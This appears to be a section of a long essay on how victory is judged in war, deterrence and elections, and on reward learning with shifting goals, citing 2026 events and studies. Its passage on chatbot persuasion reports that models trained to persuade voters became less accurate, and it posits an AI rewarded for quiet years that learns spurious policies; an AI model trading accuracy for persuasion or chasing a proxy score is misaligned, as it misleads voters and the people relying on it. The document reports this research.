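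In early December, the mediators disagreed. Jared Kushner, one of Trump's envoys, described "very, very positive progress" on security guarantees. A day later, unnamed NATO officials said Rubio had told them Russia was not serious about peace, according to *Marco Rubio casts doubt on Russian seriousness in peace talks, WSJ reports* (Hyatt, 2026). Zelensky had said he was ready for a ceasefire on the current front line. Trump called this progress, though it had long been Ukraine's position.

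### Fixed stakes and unseen beliefs

The basic model holds the value of the prize constant, but a government that learns how the enemy treats people in occupied towns may want those towns back more than it did before. The model can describe the result, because Fearon measures costs relative to the stakes. If both countries come to value the province twice as much, the costs in the first example fall to 0.05 and 0.075, and the range shrinks from 0.5–0.75 to 0.55–0.675. But the model cannot predict when the value will change. Ramos-Mercado's *Reasons for Peace* partly addresses this with a model in which a side may enter a war out of vengeance or ethnic hatred and so refuse to adjust its demands, but each side still has its motive from the beginning.

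Beliefs are another weak point, because researchers can count battles and deaths but rarely know what a cabinet thought its chances were on a given day. They can make almost any war fit the model if they are free to choose *p* and the costs. Fearon himself noted that if hidden military strength often mattered, leaders in a crisis should sometimes take an enemy's refusal to back down as a sign that their own side was less likely to win. He knew of no clear case in the diplomatic records, though leaders often did revise their view of an enemy's resolve. The political scientist Jonathan Kirshner doubts that shared information would produce shared estimates at all. Sports commentators, for example, watch the same matches and still predict different winners.

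The model can also oversimplify how wars end, because a range between two governments leaves out groups that neither of them controls. The United States defeated Saddam Hussein's army within weeks in 2003, but it then faced years of fighting against people who had not been party to the original dispute.

### What a better strategist could gain

In the example where A does not know B's costs, A expects 0.675 from its best demand. If A could tell which type of B it faced, it would demand 0.65 or 0.85, expect 0.75, and never have to fight. B would do no worse, since it gets what war would have given it in either case. A strategist with better estimates could therefore be very valuable without winning any battles. It could also find signals that a bluffer would not send but that carry less risk of war than mobilising an army.

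Better estimates still have limits. Some of what A needs to know depends on decisions B's leaders have not yet made. And if A announces that its strategist puts *p* at 0.6, B has the same reason to doubt the figure as Russia had to doubt a Japanese boast. B might believe an estimate it could check, but checking would mean seeing A's forces and plans, which would give away part of A's advantage.

Skill can also make a commitment problem worse. A country about to acquire a far better strategist is like A in the example where A's chance of winning doubles within a year. It may intend to be generous, but its neighbour has to consider what the country could demand later, and may decide to fight while the odds are still good. To prevent this, the stronger country would have to visibly give up some of its advantage or accept a guarantor able to punish it.

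A side can end a war without the enemy's consent only if it can keep the enemy disarmed, and few countries can do that to a large neighbour. According to the *Foreign Affairs* article, neither Ukraine nor Russia can do it to the other, and none of the strategies open to the United States and Europe could end the war unless Putin agreed.

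## How is success judged when it means that nothing happened?

Many countries keep armies mainly to prevent attacks. When this succeeds, there is no battle, treaty or ceasefire to examine. The island garrison described earlier had this problem.

### Deterrence and compellence

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished two uses of threats. Deterrence is a threat meant to keep an enemy from doing something. Compellence, a word he coined, is pressure meant to make an enemy do something, such as leave territory it has taken. A government that wants to deter says what it will do if the enemy crosses a line, and then waits, possibly for ever. A government that wants to compel has to act first and keep up the pressure until the enemy complies. It also has to set a deadline, because otherwise the enemy can keep promising to comply later.

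Most scholars consider compellence harder than deterrence, partly because an army that withdraws under threat is humiliated in public. A government that decides not to invade can say it never meant to, and that may be true.

The Gulf crisis of 1990–91 involved both deterrence and compellence. After Iraq seized Kuwait in August 1990, the United States sent troops to Saudi Arabia to deter a further invasion. The United Nations Security Council later gave Iraq until 15 January 1991 to leave Kuwait. Iraq stayed, so compellence had clearly failed. Iraq did not invade Saudi Arabia that autumn, but whether this was a success for deterrence depends on whether Saddam Hussein had planned to go further than Kuwait.

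When compellence succeeds, there is an event to study, though it may have several causes. In October 1962 President John F. Kennedy blockaded Cuba to make the Soviet Union remove its missiles, and the Soviets removed them. But Kennedy had also promised not to invade Cuba and had privately agreed to take American missiles out of Turkey, so historians still debate how much the threat contributed.

A would-be attacker can use the same comparison as a government choosing its war aims, and attack if *p* × V, its chance of success times the value of the prize, exceeds the cost C. A defender can lower *p*, which strategists call deterrence by denial, or raise C, which they call deterrence by punishment. If a neighbour has an even chance of taking an undefended island and would lose 15 in the attempt, it attacks when the island is worth more than 30 to it. A garrison that lowers the neighbour's chance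 to 0.3 raises that threshold to 50.

The garrison therefore matters only if the neighbour values the island at between 30 and 50. Below 30 the neighbour would not attack even without the garrison, and above 50 it attacks despite the garrison. Years of peace suggest that the value is below 50, but they don't show whether it is above 30.

### What twenty quiet years can show

Real enemies are less predictable, so the defender has to reason about probabilities. The table gives four possible situations in which the defender has kept up its threat for 20 years.

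| Situation | Yearly chance of attack with the threat | Without it | Chance of 20 quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The threat prevents attacks | 1% | 10% | 0.82 |
| The enemy was never likely to attack | 1% | 1% | 0.82 |
| The enemy is dangerous and the threat is useless | 10% | 10% | 0.12 |
| The threat provokes the enemy | 1% | 0.5% | 0.82 |

The last column is the yearly chance of peace raised to the 20th power, for example 0.99²⁰ = 0.82. Twenty quiet years are evidence against the useless threat, because they are almost seven times as likely in any of the other situations. A defender that first considered all four situations equally likely should now put the useless threat at about 5% and each of the others at about 32%.

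Neither a longer record nor an attack would distinguish those three cases. As long as the defender's threat stays in place, the yearly chance of attack is 1% in each, so any given history is equally likely in all three. The defender could tell them apart by removing the threat and waiting, but few governments would risk a war to find out whether their army had been necessary.

### Which cases count as deterrence?

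Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by studying crises in which somebody made an explicit threat. In *What Makes Deterrence Work?* (1984), Paul Huth and Bruce Russett collected 54 cases from 1900 to 1980 in which one country threatened another and a third country tried to protect the target. They judged that deterrence had succeeded in 31 of them, or 57%.

Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein reexamined Huth and Russett's cases in *Deterrence: The Elusive Dependent Variable* (1990) and accepted only about ten as deterrence. They wanted evidence that the supposed attacker had seriously considered attacking and that the supposed defender had tried to stop it. They thought most of the cases lacked at least one of these, and they classed a few others as compellence. Huth and Russett defended their approach in a reply the same year.

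The stricter standard affects successes more than failures. An attack is good evidence that the attacker meant to attack, but a crisis that ends quietly may have involved a bluff. Suppose that in 20 of the 31 successes the enemy never intended to fight. Dropping these would leave 11 successes in 34 cases and lower the success rate from 57% to 32%.

Lebow and Stein ask the right question, because nobody can deter an attack that nobody was considering. But the evidence they ask for would mostly be in cabinet papers that governments keep secret or never write, and a leader who backed down has reason to claim that he had been bluffing. With only ten cases left, changing the verdict on one would move the success rate by ten percentage points. The larger list is easier to analyse, but it measures something different: how often an open threat fails when somebody opposes it.

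### The wars that never reached a crisis

Even a perfectly coded list of crises would give a misleading picture of how well deterrence works. Political scientists distinguish general deterrence, the standing threat that keeps enemies from challenging a country, from immediate deterrence, a specific warning given once a challenge has begun. A crisis begins only after general deterrence has failed. Fearon argued in *Signaling Versus the Balance of Power and Interests* (1994) that the crises we observe are therefore a biased sample. An enemy that challenges a strongly defended country already knew about the defences, so it is probably unusually determined.

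The invented figures below compare 100 disputes in which the threatened country has a powerful formal ally with 100 in which it does not. In the second group, a powerful friend may still issue a warning during a crisis.

| | Formal ally | No formal ally |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 100 | 100 |
| Enemy starts a crisis | 10 | 40 |
| Enemy attacks despite a warning | 6 | 12 |
| Crises that end without an attack | 40% | 70% |

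The alliance halves the number of attacks. But a researcher who saw only the crises would find that warnings work less often when there is an alliance, and might conclude that alliances are harmful. Formal alliances similarly seemed to go with failure in Huth and Russett's data, and Fearon's argument offers a way to explain this. To measure the effect properly, a researcher would also need to count the disputes in which the enemy never started a crisis, and it is hard to say how many there were.

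### Stopping short in Korea

A side fighting a limited war must also decide how much success is enough, because it stops short of defeating its enemy. In the Korean War, the answer changed twice within a year.

North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950. Two days later the Security Council recommended that members help the South repel the attack and restore peace, which most governments took to mean restoring the border at the 38th parallel. In September General Douglas MacArthur landed troops behind the North Korean army at Incheon, and the army collapsed. MacArthur's forces could now restore the border and, apparently, take the whole country. On 7 October the United Nations General Assembly called for a unified, democratic Korea, and American troops crossed the parallel.

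China had tried to deter American troops from going north. Its premier, Zhou Enlai, told the Indian ambassador in early October that China would intervene if they did. American officials distrusted the ambassador and thought China was bluffing. By the end of November a large Chinese army was driving the Americans south, and in January 1951 Seoul fell for the second time. Because the threat failed, it left an unmistakable record, which a successful threat does not.

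By the spring the front was back near the parallel, and the Truman administration returned to its original aim. MacArthur wanted to carry the war to China and wrote that there was "no substitute for victory". Truman dismissed him in April. Giving up the aim of unification was sound by Clausewitz's rule, because China's entry had made success less likely and increased the sacrifice it would require. The decision to go north was also a response to new estimates, but the administration gave too little weight to the warning.

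Armistice talks in Korea began in July 1951 and took two years. The longest dispute was over whether to send prisoners home against their will, an issue that had played no part in the decision to fight. Close to half of American casualties came after the talks began. The armistice of July 1953 left the front near the prewar border and let prisoners refuse to return.

The United States achieved its June 1950 aim in Korea but not its October aim. Arreguín-Toft counted the stalemate as a defeat for the strong side, but it was close to what the Security Council had asked for.

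The settlement also made deterrence the aim again. American troops have stayed in South Korea since 1953, and North Korea has not launched another full-scale invasion. If the chance of one had been 10% each year, the chance of 73 years without one would be less than one in 2,000. If it had been 1% each year, the chance would be about 48%. Both results are the same whether or not the troops were responsible for keeping the risk at that level.

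In Korea, there is slightly more evidence for deterrence than the absence of war. The United States withdrew its combat troops from the South in 1949, and the North invaded a year later, which suggests that their presence matters. But this is only one comparison, and 1949 was also the year the Communists won the Chinese civil war and the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb.

### NATO's theory of victory

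On 12 October 2026 General Alexus Grynkewich, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, presented a "theory of victory" at the Warsaw Security Forum. A theory of victory explains why certain actions should bring about the desired result. *A Theory of Victory?* (Duyvesteyn, 2026) distinguishes it from a strategy, which also includes the means and methods.

The plan has three steps, which Grynkewich called block, blunt and break. NATO would first stop an invading force at the border. If the attack continued, drones, sensors and electronic jamming would help stop it gaining ground. If the enemy still kept attacking, NATO would destroy the supply lines and command posts behind its army. UA.NEWS's *NATO Has Developed a Victory Plan in Case of a Russian Attack*, which relays reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, lists Kaliningrad and the area around St Petersburg among the possible targets. Grynkewich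 did not name Russia in the speech, but he clearly meant it. Fox News' *NATO warns Russia* (2026) quotes him as saying that NATO would ensure "any attack, against any ally, proves utterly futile". He also said that NATO does not seek the attacker's strategic defeat.

This is mainly deterrence by denial, since it aims to lower Russia's *p*. *A European Theory of Victory* (2026), from HCSS, a research institute in The Hague, is about compellence instead. It describes what Europe would have to do to make Russia end its war in Ukraine, and if that worked, everyone would see the fighting stop.

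Deterrence is one of two kinds of success in NATO's plan, and it may have worked if Russia never attacks. Before the speech, Grynkewich told a Polish broadcaster that the alliance wins by deterring. But he also said that the risk of a large attack was relatively low because the war in Ukraine was occupying Russia's forces, according to Gândul's *Comandantul suprem al NATO în Europa avertizează Rusia*. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, had seen no sign that Russia was preparing a conventional attack, as iDNES.cz's *Teorie vítězství. Velitel NATO Grynkewich sepsal plán vojenské vítězství nad Ruskem* reported. If Russia doesn't attack NATO in 2027, that would therefore be weak evidence that the plan worked. Years without an attack after the war in Ukraine ends would be stronger evidence, because Russia would then have troops to spare, but it might still have had no wish to attack.

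If Russia does attack, success means stopping it, which is easier to observe and which an army can largely do without the enemy's consent. Ending the war is harder. Duyvesteyn objects that the theory doesn't explain how military success would lead to a political settlement, or when Russia would give up fighting. In tv3.lt's *Rusija jau testuoja Vakarų ribas*, Tomas Jermalavičius of the International Centre for Defence and Security in Tallinn similarly argues that Russia could keep supplying the war from its own industry and strike cities far from the front, and that NATO could get stuck in one of the three phases. He calls the plan operational rather than strategic because it covers how to fight a campaign but not how to win a war against an enemy trying to break NATO.

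The Korean War suggests a partial reply to the critics. The 1953 armistice settled none of the political questions, but South Korea survived, so a defender can achieve a limited aim by agreeing with the enemy only on where to stop. It may then have to guard that line for decades. The war also supports the critics, because the two sides fought for two years after the front had stabilised before they reached that agreement.

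Critics disagree about whether the aim is too modest. In an opinion piece for the Ukrainian outlet NV, one participant at the forum argued that the plan would give the Kremlin clear rules rather than frighten it, because Russia would know in advance that it did not risk strategic defeat. Russian doctrine allows a nuclear response to a conventional attack that threatens the state's existence or sovereignty, and the Russian newspaper Kommersant argued that the third step would be such an attack. Threatening more would address the first objection by raising the losses Russia could expect from attacking, but it would also raise the risk of nuclear war if deterrence failed.

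Limited-war theorists after Korea faced the same trade-off. During that war American aircraft were generally forbidden to bomb Chinese territory, which made it a sanctuary, a place one side chooses to spare. Milevski, a strategy scholar at Leiden, argues that Western planning for the defence of the Baltic states has mostly treated Russia as a plausible sanctuary too. Strikes near St Petersburg would break with that assumption, but only partly if they were limited to targets supporting a Russian attack.

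James Stavridis, who held Grynkewich's post from 2009 to 2013, defended the plan as coherent in a column on the Bulgarian site Actualno. He noted that Grynkewich had once worked for him. When he took the post, he recalled, the Baltic military chiefs told him that NATO had no workable plan to defend them, and he wrote that they were right. By that standard the new plan is progress, whether or not it covers how a war would end.

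There is also disagreement about what would count as an attack. Article 5 of NATO's treaty treats an armed attack on one member as an attack on all. Harry Nedelcu of the consultancy Rasmussen Global told Górski, in *NATO's theory of conventional victory is not enough*, that Russia would more likely use sabotage and political interference below that threshold, which could destroy belief in NATO's deterrence without an invasion. Grynkewich has said that NATO's leaders are deliberately vague about what would trigger Article 5. Adevărul's *Teoria Victoriei lansată de NATO și două întrebări fără răspuns* mentions a largely theoretical proposal to treat a long series of smaller attacks as equivalent to an armed one. Vagueness may help to deter Russia, which can't be sure how much it can get away with, but it also makes success harder to judge. If only an invasion counts as failure, NATO could be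 judged successful even if its members suffer more sabotage every year.

### What could a learner use instead?

Suppose someone trained an AI to advise a government on deterrence and gave it a reward of 1 for every year without an attack. In a country with a garrison, the AI would learn to favour whatever the government had been doing in those years, including measures that had no effect on whether the country was attacked.

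Reinforcement learning usually handles this by trying alternatives, as AlphaZero's simulations do when they sometimes explore moves that look weak. Here, that would mean withdrawing the garrison. Twenty years without it would be informative, because the chance of seeing no attack would be 82% if the neighbour was harmless and 12% if the garrison had been needed. But in that last case, there would be an 88% chance of at least one attack during the experiment.

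Indirect evidence is easier to get. A formal model can narrow the question. In the island example, what matters is whether the neighbour values the island at between 30 and 50, but the model can't be used to find that value. Wargames can help to estimate *p*. RAND, an American research organisation, ran a series of wargames on the Baltic states in 2014 and 2015, and in every game Russian forces reached the outskirts of Tallinn or Riga within 60 hours. That was good reason to think that NATO's defences there were weak, but not that Russia wanted to invade. Games in which language models play the governments can produce many more results, but they have the same limitation, and the models may not behave like real leaders.

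Crises that nearly became wars are better evidence of what the enemy wants. Suppose analysts believe that a neighbour held back by the garrison has a 60% chance of testing it at least once in 20 years and withdrawing after a warning, while a neighbour with little interest in the island has a 20% chance of doing so. If they start by considering the two kinds of neighbour equally likely, the probability that the garrison is needed rises to 75% if such a crisis occurs and falls to 33% if none does.

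A shift of that size can decide a policy. Suppose the garrison costs 2 a year and an attack would cost 50. If the garrison is needed, it lowers the yearly chance of attack by nine percentage points, saving 4.5 a year on average. It is worth keeping if the chance that it is needed exceeds 2 / 4.5, or about 44%. The analysts would therefore keep it after a crisis and withdraw it after 20 years without one.

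Training needs far more than the one update the analysts get in 20 years, and the size of that update depends on the 0.6 and 0.2 they assumed. If the true figures were 0.4 and 0.3, the crisis would raise the chance only to 57%. Old archives can improve such guesses, but they have gaps too. In 2005 Poland released a 1979 Warsaw Pact plan for an advance to the Rhine within days. Because the plan assumed that NATO had used nuclear weapons first, it showed how the Pact expected to fight but not whether its leaders would have started a war.

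## Do elections have a clear win condition?

Voters usually learn within days who won an election, whereas a government can rarely prove that its army prevented a war. Both sides in an election know the rules before they start, because the law specifies the date, who may vote, how officials count the ballots and what total wins. Counting also takes few resources compared with campaigning. In a two-candidate race, the contest for votes is close to zero-sum, because a voter who switches sides takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other.

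Elections are therefore a good test of the argument that the lack of a score is the main thing holding AI back in war. If that is right, campaigning should be much easier for AI to master.

### When the count is in dispute

The US presidential election of 2000 depended on Florida, whose 25 electoral votes would give either George W. Bush or Al Gore the presidency. Many counties used punch cards, and some voters had dented the card without making a hole. State law required officials recounting ballots by hand to look for the voter's intent, and counties disagreed about whether a dent showed it. Florida certified Bush as the winner by 537 votes out of almost six million. On 12 December the US Supreme Court stopped a further recount, and Gore conceded the next day.

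In the 2000 US presidential election, the Bush and Gore campaigns agreed that whoever had the most votes in Florida won the state, but they disagreed about which marks on a ballot counted as votes. A group of news organisations later paid researchers to examine Florida's rejected ballots. The results suggested that Bush would still have won if officials had finished the recounts Gore asked for, but that Gore would have won narrowly if they had examined every rejected ballot in the state.

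The dispute over the 2000 presidential election lasted only 36 days because both candidates accepted the Supreme Court's decision. Governments at war have no such court. Losing candidates do not always accept the result, though. After the 2020 election, Donald Trump refused to concede, and his supporters stormed the Capitol while Congress was counting the electoral votes. Congress finished the count by the next morning. The winner was still decided by electoral votes because judges and officials, including many Republicans, enforced the rule. Disputes like these are rare, so an AI that learned from thousands of elections would seldom be misled by them.

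### Office, votes and policy

A more common difficulty is that winning an election may not be what a party wants most. In *A Behavioral Theory of Competitive Political Parties* (1990), the political scientist Kaare Strøm treated office, votes and policy as separate goals that parties pursue. Votes are useful mainly because they bring government posts and influence over laws, and a party often has to compromise on one goal to achieve more of another. A small party that joins a coalition gets ministries but must support compromises its voters dislike, so some parties stay out of government.

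Britain's Liberal Democrats won 57 seats in 2010 and joined a Conservative-led government. They obtained several ministries, an income-tax cut for low earners, and a referendum on a new voting system, which they lost. Their candidates had pledged to oppose any rise in university tuition fees, but their ministers supported a large one. The party won eight seats in the 2015 election.

Members of the party could agree on these facts and still disagree about whether joining the government was a success. An adviser whose only goal was to win seats in 2015 would probably have told the party to stay out, while one who cared most about tax policy might have told it to join. Election law determines who wins each seat, but not how much a seat is worth compared with a tax cut, or a ministry today compared with votes in five years. In the terms used earlier, the win condition of an election is clear,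 but the party's own victory condition may be contested.

### Learning from randomised trials

Even a campaign that wants only votes learns little from an election, because it makes thousands of decisions and gets one result every few years, which also depends on the economy and the opponent. This is the credit assignment problem again, and a campaign cannot rerun its election millions of times to find out which decisions helped.

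Campaigns can instead run randomised trials within an election. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 existing field experiments with nine new studies they ran with Working America, a group that sends canvassers door to door. Most of the new studies were randomised.

1. The group recruited voters for online surveys that covered many subjects, so that people would not connect the surveys with the campaign.
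2. Canvassers visited these voters. Chance determined whether a voter heard a message about the candidates or a placebo message. The two scripts began identically, so the people who answered the door were comparable in both groups.
3. The group surveyed everyone the canvassers had reached, and the researchers compared the two groups' support for the candidate.

Any difference between the groups comes from the message or from chance. To see how large a trial has to be, code a vote for the candidate as 1 and a vote for the opponent as 0. In an evenly divided electorate, this number has a standard deviation of 0.5. With *n* people in each group, the standard error of the difference, which is its typical chance variation, is

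SE = √(0.5²/*n* + 0.5²/*n*) = 0.5 × √(2/*n*)

By convention, researchers call a result significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of reaching that threshold, the true effect δ must be about 0.84 standard errors larger still, or 2.8 in all. Setting δ = 2.8 × SE and solving for *n* gives

*n* = 2 × 0.5² × 2.8² / δ² = 3.92 / δ²

| True effect on vote choice | People needed in each group |
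|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,600 |
| 2 points | 9,800 |
| 1 point | 39,000 |
| 0.3 points | 440,000 |

A trial that could detect a 0.3-point effect would need about 880,000 people, more than live in an average US House district. Asking people about their views beforehand makes the comparison more precise. If their earlier answers predicted 80% of the variation in their later ones, about 87,000 people in each group would be enough, which is still far more than most campaigns could manage.

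An effect of 0.3 points, or one changed vote per 333 conversations, can still be worth having. Gore would have won Florida if 269 Bush voters had switched to him. At that rate, his campaign would have needed about 90,000 more conversations in a state with almost six million voters. A campaign might therefore win because of a tactic without being able to show that the tactic worked.

### What campaign contact achieves

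Kalla and Broockman concluded that the best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on vote choice in general elections is zero. For conversations at the door or by phone in the last two months before the election, the average effect was 0.58 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.50 to 1.66. The interval excludes large average effects but includes effects of 0.3 or even 1.5 points.

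Persuasion appeared to work earlier in the year, but its effect faded. In Ohio in late summer 2016, canvassers raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate by 0.12 standard deviations, or about six points, measured soon afterwards. By election day the estimated effect was zero. Kalla and Broockman think voters return to their party as election day approaches and they hear from both sides. Contact seems to have a larger effect where the ballot shows no party labels. Across ballot measures, in which people vote directly on a law, contact moved votes by about three points.

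Some campaigns, such as Working America's, have used early experiments to find which voters respond and then sent canvassers to similar people. Kalla and Broockman (2017) report in a short brief that in one state this approach produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than targeting by polls and intuition. This estimate is less secure than those from the randomised trials, because it compares voters whom the group chose to contact with other voters. In their longer paper, they warn that such exceptions could be flukes.

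Advertising trials are cheaper, since researchers can show people an advertisement online and survey them at once. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, analysed 146 such trials, which tested 617 advertisements from 51 American campaigns on more than 500,000 people. They found it hard to predict which advertisements would persuade, so testing helped. But the gains go mainly to campaigns with enough money to show the best advertisement to many voters, according to the summary in Berkman Klein Center's *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (2024). The trials measure what people say just after watching, which is a proxy for how they vote weeks later.

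### Can chatbots persuade voters?

To detect a tactic that moves votes by two percentage points, a campaign needs a trial about 1/44 the size of one that could detect a 0.3-point effect. Recent experiments suggest that conversations with AI can have effects of two points or more, at least on what people say they think.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, also published in *Science*) tested how well 19 language models could persuade 76,977 people on 707 political issues. Training models specifically to persuade raised their persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and better instructions raised it by as much as 27%, while tailoring arguments to the individual or using a larger model made less difference. A check of 466,769 of the models' factual claims found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.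 An AI can therefore already improve at political persuasion by learning from a score, but the score measures opinions just after a conversation and does not reflect the loss of accuracy.

In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with an AI model that argued for one of the two leading candidates before the 2024 American, 2025 Canadian and 2025 Polish elections. Two months before the American vote, more than 2,300 participants rated their preference on a 100-point scale. The model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, about four times the effect of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020, according to The Doctor Will See You Now, a health news site.

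A shift of 3.9 points on this scale does not mean that 3.9% of Trump voters changed sides, because someone who moves from 10 to 14, where 100 is full support for Harris, will still vote for Trump. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later, according to an online summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. Nature Asia (2025) noted that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the effect would be the same in a real campaign.

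*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared the persuasiveness of AI models and skilled people. Participants in Britain rated a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The table shows how far the human persuaders moved opinions compared with the control group, and how much further the AI moved them.

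| Human persuaders | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Some debaters then spent about eight hours studying the AI that had beaten them, and still trailed it by 4.1 points. The AI's lead disappeared only when the researchers limited its messages to the length and speed of the debaters' messages, which cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from the quantity of its claims, which would matter less where voters won't read long messages.

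The effects also faded. In a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In another experiment, people who talked with an AI gave 14.7 percentage points more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than people who talked with professional fundraisers. About four and a half months later, neither group gave detectably more than people who had talked about something else.

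An AI that is good at changing opinions may not be equally good at getting people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions. In the second of their two experiments, a conversation with an AI raised the signing rate by 19.7 percentage points. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Arguing with facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already had. A campaign that trained its AI on opinion surveys might therefore choose the wrong methods for getting its supporters to vote.

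None of these experiments recorded votes or turnout, or included an opposing campaign. Suppose that a chatbot wins over two of every 100 voters it talks to, and that both campaigns use equally good ones. If one campaign reaches 30% of voters and the other 25%, and the effects otherwise cancel, the net shift is 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.1 percentage points. In Florida in 2000, that would have moved about 6,000 voters, far more than Gore needed. But this advantage depends on reaching more voters, and reaching people who have not agreed to talk is much harder than persuading volunteers to talk for 14 minutes in a paid survey.

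An opponent could also try to make voters harder to persuade. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found, in experiments with 3,208 Americans, that a short warning before a conversation with a chatbot cut the chatbot's persuasive effect by nearly half. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), which used 60 British policy issues, also found that disclosing the intent to persuade reduced persuasion. Unlike chess pieces, voters can change how they respond, so a method that worked in one election may fail in the next.

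### The midterms of November 2026

On 3 November 2026, Democrats won both houses of Congress. They took seven Senate seats from the Republicans, according to early counts in Mint's *US midterm election results 2026* (2026). Vice President JD Vance called the Iran war the primary reason for his party's poor result. Trump agreed that the war had contributed by raising petrol prices, but said he would do it again. In mid-September, petrol averaged more than $4.40 a gallon and diesel reached a record of almost $6.40. Gulf News' *US voters fire back* (2026), an opinion article, cites exit polls in which 74% of voters called the war a crucial or major factor in their choice.

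Those answers do not measure how many seats the Republicans lost because of the war. Some voters who called the war a major factor may have supported it, and others would have voted against the Republicans anyway. The president's party has lost House seats in every midterm since the Second World War except 1998 and 2002. Estimating the war's effect would require knowing how the same election would have gone without it.

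The war had no end date, but the midterms influenced its timing before anyone voted. Trump had repeatedly warned that Washington would wait until after the elections to resume attacks, Mint reported. After the vote, he said that major new strikes were very unlikely, though American forces remained "locked and loaded". He also told Vance, who had been considering new talks with Iran, to concentrate on a campaign against fraud at home, according to ETV Bharat. These decisions may have reflected the election result, but oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz were also close to prewar levels, which made a deal less urgent.

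The result leaves Trump considerable freedom. He remains commander-in-chief, and presidents have long claimed the power to order limited military operations without asking Congress first. If the new Congress, which meets on 3 January 2027, passes a law to restrict the war, he can veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. The Democrats have more power over funding. Trump said in November that the war was funded through January, and any further funding that needs a new law will also need their votes, because a majority in one house can refuse to pass it and he cannot veto that refusal.

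Trump's own office was not at stake in November, and the Constitution bars him from a third term. Republicans in Congress lost their seats partly because of a war he had started, but he decides whether to continue it. That weakens the pressure an election can put on a president's war aims, although he may still care about his party, his laws and his reputation.

Iran's leaders did not expect the vote to change American policy. The supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, reportedly said that anyone who thought it would was "deeply mistaken". Michael Singh, a former White House adviser on the Middle East, told ETV Bharat that he expected the stalemate over the strait to last for some time. Voters were not asked which terms to accept from Iran, and Democrats who want to end the war will have to decide that.

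## Can a machine learn by reward when the goal is unknown or changing?

The Democrats know how many seats they won in November 2026, but they have no similar measure for deciding which terms to accept from Iran. A learning system working for them would also lack a rule for scoring a settlement. AlphaZero needed a rule for scoring outcomes, but newer methods can train systems whose goals vary or have never been written down. These methods handle some faults in a victory condition much better than others.

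### Goals that shift

Textbook reinforcement learning assumes that the same result earns the same reward throughout training. When this is false, researchers call the problem non-stationary, and the simplest response is to let the program forget. Suppose it plays simulated wars and keeps an estimate *V* of how good it is to end with a strait open and the neighbour's navy intact. After each war that ends this way with a reward *r*, it updates

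*V* ← *V* + α(*r* − *V*)

where α, the step size, sets how much the latest result counts. A program that averages all its results equally uses a smaller α each time. If the government wanted only an open strait for the first hundred wars, each scored 1. If it then decides that the navy must go too, each new war scores 0, and after another hundred the average is still 0.5. With α fixed at 0.1, *V* falls below 0.5 after seven wars and below 0.1 after 22. In exchange, the estimate becomes noisier, because it is only as precise as an average of 19 results, however many the program has seen.

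Forgetting old results works if new ones arrive much faster than the aim changes. A simulator can supply results that quickly, but a real war has only one final outcome, and the government may change its aim several times before it.

A government that changes its aim can also give the program the new goal as an input. In goal-conditioned learning, the policy takes both the current state and the current goal, so the same program can act differently when the goal changes. Horde, a 2011 method, learned a separate value function for each goal but updated all of them from the same experience, according to *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020). In 2015 Tom Schaul and colleagues replaced the separate functions with a single network called a universal value function. It is written *V*(*s*, *g*) and estimates how well the program will do from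 state *s* if its goal is *g*. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes a common design in which the network turns the state and the goal into separate lists of numbers and then combines them. Similar goals get similar numbers, so a program that has learned to capture one bridge can use some of what it learned to capture the next.

A program that seldom reaches its goal still has little to learn from. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) illustrated this in *Hindsight Experience Replay* with a row of switches. The program flips one switch at a time and receives −1 at every step until the row matches a target pattern. Forty switches have about a trillion possible patterns, so an untrained program practically never receives any other reward. They stored each attempt under its original goal and again under a goal the program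 happened to reach, so that a failed attempt at one pattern became a successful attempt at another. A standard algorithm could solve rows of up to 13 switches without this method and up to 50 with it. The method also taught a simulated robot arm to push, slide and lift objects, and the trained policies worked on a physical robot.

By the same logic, an army that set out to take a town but captured only the bridge outside it has shown how to capture a bridge. The program can relabel the attempt without deceiving anyone because it also keeps the original record, whereas a politician who announced afterwards that the bridge had been the aim all along would be making an excuse. But Andrychowicz and colleagues assume that the goal affects only what the program does, not how the world responds. An enemy who hears that an army wants only the bridge may give it up, while one who fears for its capital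 will fight for every house. A campaign fought for one announced aim may therefore be a poor guide to a campaign for another.

### Agents that play games they have never seen

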